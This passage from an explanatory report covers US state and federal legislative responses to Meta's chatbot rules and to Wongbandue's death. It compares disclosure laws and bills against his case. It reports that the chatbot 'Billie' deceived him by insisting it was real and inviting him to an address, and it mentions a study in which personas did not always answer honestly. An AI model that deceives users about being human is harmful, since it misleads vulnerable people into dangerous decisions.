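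## How lawmakers responded, August 2025 to December 2026

Politicians responded more to Meta's rules for its chatbots, which Reuters revealed alongside the story of Wongbandue's death, than to the death itself. Most of what senators said and asked for in the following weeks concerned minors.

On 15 August 2025, Kathy Hochul, the governor of New York, wrote on X that a man in New Jersey had died after "being lured by a chatbot that lied to him", and added, "That's on Meta." In the full post, which Movieguide reproduced, she also said that New York required chatbots to disclose that they were not real, and that every state should do the same. If technology companies would not build basic safeguards, she wrote, Congress needed to act.

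New York had already passed such a law. BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) reported on it in May, when few people outside the family knew about Wongbandue. The law was not yet in force when Hochul cited it, as the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* gives its start date as 5 November 2025. That month, she sent AI companies an open letter reminding them that the law now applied, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025).

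### The senators' first reactions

Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, called for an immediate congressional investigation on the day the stories appeared. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, supported an investigation and used the report to argue for the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill that would give social media companies an explicit duty of care towards minors. Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, said AI needed safeguards "especially when the health and safety of kids is at risk". These reactions appear in a Reuters article that Blackburn's office reprinted as *ICYMI in Reuters* (2025). Neither that article nor The Hill's *Meta faces backlash over ‘sensual’ chatbot conversations with children* mentions Wongbandue.

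Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, told The Hill that Section 230 does not protect chatbots like Meta's, "which are entirely created by the company, not users", and that Meta should be responsible for any harm they cause. Section 230 is the US law that shields internet companies from liability for what their users post. Wyden's argument also applies to adults. Evelyn Douek drew a similar distinction between hosting troubling material and producing it.

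Wyden was giving his view of the law, not a court's ruling. Even if a court agreed with him, Meta would lose only one defence. A family suing over a death like Wongbandue's would still have to prove that the chatbot caused it, and nobody has explained why Wongbandue fell.

### Hawley's inquiry

On 15 August, Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg that the Senate subcommittee he chairs, on crime and counterterrorism, would investigate whether Meta's AI products enabled "exploitation, deception, or other criminal harms to children". Hawley (2025) did not mention Wongbandue in the letter, but he demanded every version of the Content Risk Standards, along with safety reviews and incident logs mentioning any of several subjects, including "in-person meetups". Read literally, this request would cover records of Billie inviting adults to visit. Those records might show when Meta learned of the death and whether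 anyone had warned the company about these invitations.

Four days later ten senators, including Hawley, Welch and Wyden, sent Zuckerberg a second letter, which the Office of Sen. Brian Schatz (2025) published. They wrote that relationships with Meta's chatbots had already had "disastrous consequences" and cited Horwitz's article on the death in a footnote, but did not describe the case. Ten of their eleven questions were about children or teenagers, and the other was about Meta's policy changes in 2025. In one of the ten, they asked Meta to make its AI notices more visible so that children would understand the characters were not human. The same change for adults would have addressed the small "AI" label under Billie's name.

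Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to Meta separately on 8 September. He urged the company to keep minors away from its chatbots altogether, as he had in 2023, and asked for a copy of the Content Risk Standards (Markey, 2025). His letter does not mention adults at risk.

At a hearing of Hawley's subcommittee in mid-September, three parents described harm to their children. Zuckerberg declined to testify. On 18 September Hawley sent new demands for documents to Meta, Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap, with a deadline of 17 October, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). Meta's answer to his original letter was due on 19 September. It is unclear what the company handed over.

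The subcommittee continued its work on children's safety with a November 2026 hearing on the gaming platform Roblox. It had spent much of the current Congress on harms to children online, including from chatbots (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

Lawmakers probably focused on children partly because their case was simpler. Meta had already disowned its written rule on romantic talk with minors. The problem in Wongbandue's case was a missing rule, and adults are normally free to talk to whatever they like. A senator who wanted to protect people like him also had to avoid restricting the many adults who knowingly use companion chatbots.

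### Three state laws

New York's law applies to "AI companions", which it defines as systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship. To qualify, a system must remember earlier interactions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Billie asked Wongbandue whether it should expect a kiss, but it is not known whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, so Meta could have disputed that Billie met the definition.

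*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (New York State Legislature, 2025) requires the operator to notify users clearly that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though this is required no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The other main duty, in *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), is to have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Alex Bores, who supported the law in the state Assembly, was worried about people who felt able to confide such thoughts only to a chatbot, BTPM reported. Neither section forbids the chatbot from claiming to be human.

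The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) bars anyone from using a chatbot in trade and commerce in a way that may mislead "a reasonable consumer" into thinking it is human, unless there is a clear and conspicuous notice that it is not. A free chat with a character may not count as trade and commerce. A violation counts as an unfair trade practice. The rule took effect on 24 September 2025, the date that the Maine Legislature's *Legislative Digest of Bills and Summaries of Enacted Laws* gives for that session's ordinary laws.

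California's governor approved SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, on 13 October 2025. The law, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), requires a notice that a chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. It requires reminders every three hours only for users the operator knows to be minors. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Most of the duties began on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims.

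The "reasonable person" standard would matter a great deal in a case like Wongbandue's. Meta could argue that an ordinary user would have understood the opening notice and the "AI" label, and that the legal test is not whether a confused man understood them. His family could point to the blue check mark, the chatbot's insistence that it was real, and Linda's own surprise on learning that Billie was an AI.

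### The GUARD Act

Hawley introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025 with 19 co-sponsors from both parties. Its main purpose is to keep minors away from AI companions by making companies verify users' ages. The original text, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), also required chatbots to tell users of any age that they were AI at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes. Companies would have to program them not to claim to be human or answer deceptively when a user asked whether they were human.

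The Senate Judiciary Committee replaced the bill's entire text and sent it to the full Senate on 11 May 2026. The new version defines an AI companion partly as a chatbot that presents a persistent character and holds itself out as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity, which describes Billie well. Companies would have to freeze existing companion accounts until users proved they were adults. Wongbandue would have passed that check, but if he had needed to prove his age before messaging Billie, he might have realized that Billie was different from his friends in Thailand.

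The GUARD Act's last recorded step was in May, and it had not become law by then. In August 2026, a Senate committee advanced four other bills to protect children from addictive design and chatbots, setting up a conflict with a package that the House had already passed and several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

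New York's legislature also returned to the subject in June 2026, when it unanimously passed a chatbot safety bill for young people. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) urged Hochul to sign it.

### The Senior Chatbot Protection Act

Senators Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, and Jim Justice, a Republican from West Virginia, introduced the Senior Chatbot Protection Act on 23 July 2026. Kelly had also co-sponsored the GUARD Act. His office's announcement, *Kelly Introduces Bipartisan Senior Chatbot Protection Act*, cites the "cognitively impaired 76-year-old New Jersey man" who died on his way to meet a Meta chatbot. It also cites FBI figures showing that Americans over 60 reported losing more than $7.7 billion to internet crime in 2025. Those figures cover online crime in general, so they don't show how often chatbots mislead older people.

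The U.S. Senate's *Senior Chatbot Protection Act of 2026* (2026) would protect users of every age, despite its title. It covers anyone who makes an AI chatbot available to people in the United States. A chatbot would have to disclose clearly that it is not human at the start of each conversation and at "reasonably regular intervals" during a long one. It could not falsely present itself as a human or a licensed professional.

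Companies would also have to take reasonable steps against manipulative design, including design that encourages excessive reliance, discourages people from turning to their families, or exploits "age-related cognitive limitations or impairments". Wongbandue's cognitive problems began with a stroke, so a company might argue they were not age-related, but the clause also includes limitations linked to social isolation. The senators added that companies could still build chatbots to reduce loneliness or provide "benign companionship".

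The bill would impose extra duties when a user sought advice about a high-stakes decision. It lists decisions about health care, estate planning, guardianship, and moving money or sharing financial details. The chatbot would have to tell the user to check its information with a trusted person or a professional. In a crisis, such as a medical emergency or suicidal thoughts, it would have to refer the user to appropriate help.

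The bill's list of high-stakes decisions does not include a trip to meet a stranger. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, could add similar decisions that put older adults at heightened risk. The bill would also require companies to report serious incidents every year, but only those involving a high-stakes decision or a crisis. Unless the FTC extended the list, a company might not have to report a death like Wongbandue's.

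The bill would also require companies to get users' consent before training models on their information, and to let users delete their conversations.

The FTC would enforce these duties, and state attorneys general and other state consumer protection officers could also sue. A company would normally get 60 days to correct a first violation, unless the FTC found intentional deception, a substantial risk of imminent harm or repeated violations. Each knowing or reckless violation of the consumer protection rules could carry a penalty of up to $50,000. The bill preserves families' existing rights to sue but doesn't create a new one. Most duties would begin 180 days after enactment, and the duties on crises would begin after a year.

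The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. LegiScan's *Senior Chatbot Protection Act of 2026* (2026) listed no further action as of late August. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The same is true of the GUARD Act.

### The rules applied to Wongbandue's conversation

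None of these rules was in force in March 2025. The table compares them with the facts as if they had been.

| Rule | In force | Reaches an adult in New Jersey? | Would the notices he saw have satisfied it? | Forbids the chatbot's own claim to be human? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | No | Doubtful | No |
| Maine's chatbot law | 24 September 2025 | Almost certainly not | Doubtful | Only without a clear notice |
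| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | No | Open to argument | No |
| GUARD Act, as introduced | Not law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Senior Chatbot Protection Act | Not law | Yes | Probably not | Yes |

Wongbandue was travelling to New York, but he was messaging from New Jersey, and New York's law protects people who use a companion in the state. California's law likewise covers operators who serve users in California. Maine's section has no requirement about where the consumer must be, but a court would be unlikely to apply it to a conversation with no connection to Maine.

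The notice at the top of Wongbandue's chat stated that AI had generated the messages. New York requires a statement that the user is not communicating with a human, which the notice implied but did not state. The two federal bills would require the chatbot to disclose both facts.

Repeated reminders might have helped Wongbandue less than one would expect. The conversation is about a thousand words, so if it happened in one sitting, it may well have ended before New York's three-hour reminder was due. The GUARD Act's 30-minute reminder would have been more likely to appear. If the conversation lasted several days, New York's rule would have required a new notice on each day he used the chatbot, which might have helped because he forgot things.

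The rule against claiming to be human fits the case better than any requirement to show notices at set times, because it would have applied when Wongbandue asked whether Billie was real. The three state laws and the Senior Chatbot Protection Act don't specifically prohibit a chatbot from proposing a meeting or inventing an address. But a ban on falsely representing that a chatbot is human might also cover the address, since inviting someone to an apartment implies that a person will be there.

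### Objections to the rules

It is hard to know how much any notice would help someone like Wongbandue. Linnea Laestadius's warning about reminders comes from an opinion paper, and the study of AI disclosure under professional personas measured only what models wrote. Neither tested notices on people with cognitive impairment. A useful experiment would give people with and without such impairment the same chat under different notices and ask them a day later whether they had been talking to a person.

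A ban on chatbots claiming to be human could interfere with fiction that users ask for, such as a story in which the chatbot plays a detective. The GUARD Act's original wording, which would stop a chatbot from claiming to be human at all, could prohibit such role-play. Kelly and Justice's ban on "falsely" representing that a chatbot is human leaves more room for stories the user has knowingly set up. Helping Wongbandue would not have required either bill to restrict such stories, because he was asking a sincere question.

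Companies may also struggle to guarantee compliance, since even a specific instruction to answer honestly did not always work in the persona study. This difficulty is a weak reason to let characters deceive people, but a good reason to test them before release and perhaps to put a separate check on their replies.

Ambrose (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that many chatbot bills copy ineffective ideas from social media regulation, including age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans. This is a serious objection to the GUARD Act's age checks, which would burden every adult who wanted a companion chatbot. It is a much weaker objection to a rule that chatbots must tell the truth about being machines, and Ambrose herself recommends transparency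 and targeted safeguards.

Her other concern is that companies will face different rules in each state. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states in 2026 and described the result as increasingly fragmented. Users' rights also vary by state. By the end of 2025, New York's law gave people in New York a right to a notice that it did not give to someone in Piscataway, New Jersey.

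A single national rule would solve both problems, but Horwitz reported that Meta had instead backed federal legislation to bar states from regulating AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have effectively done this, according to the Reuters article that Blackburn's office reprinted. No federal law regulated AI at the time, so the provision would have blocked new state protections without creating national ones.

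The idea returned in another form in September 2026, when senators were negotiating a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By contrast, the Senior Chatbot Protection Act would leave in place any state law that protects users at least as well.
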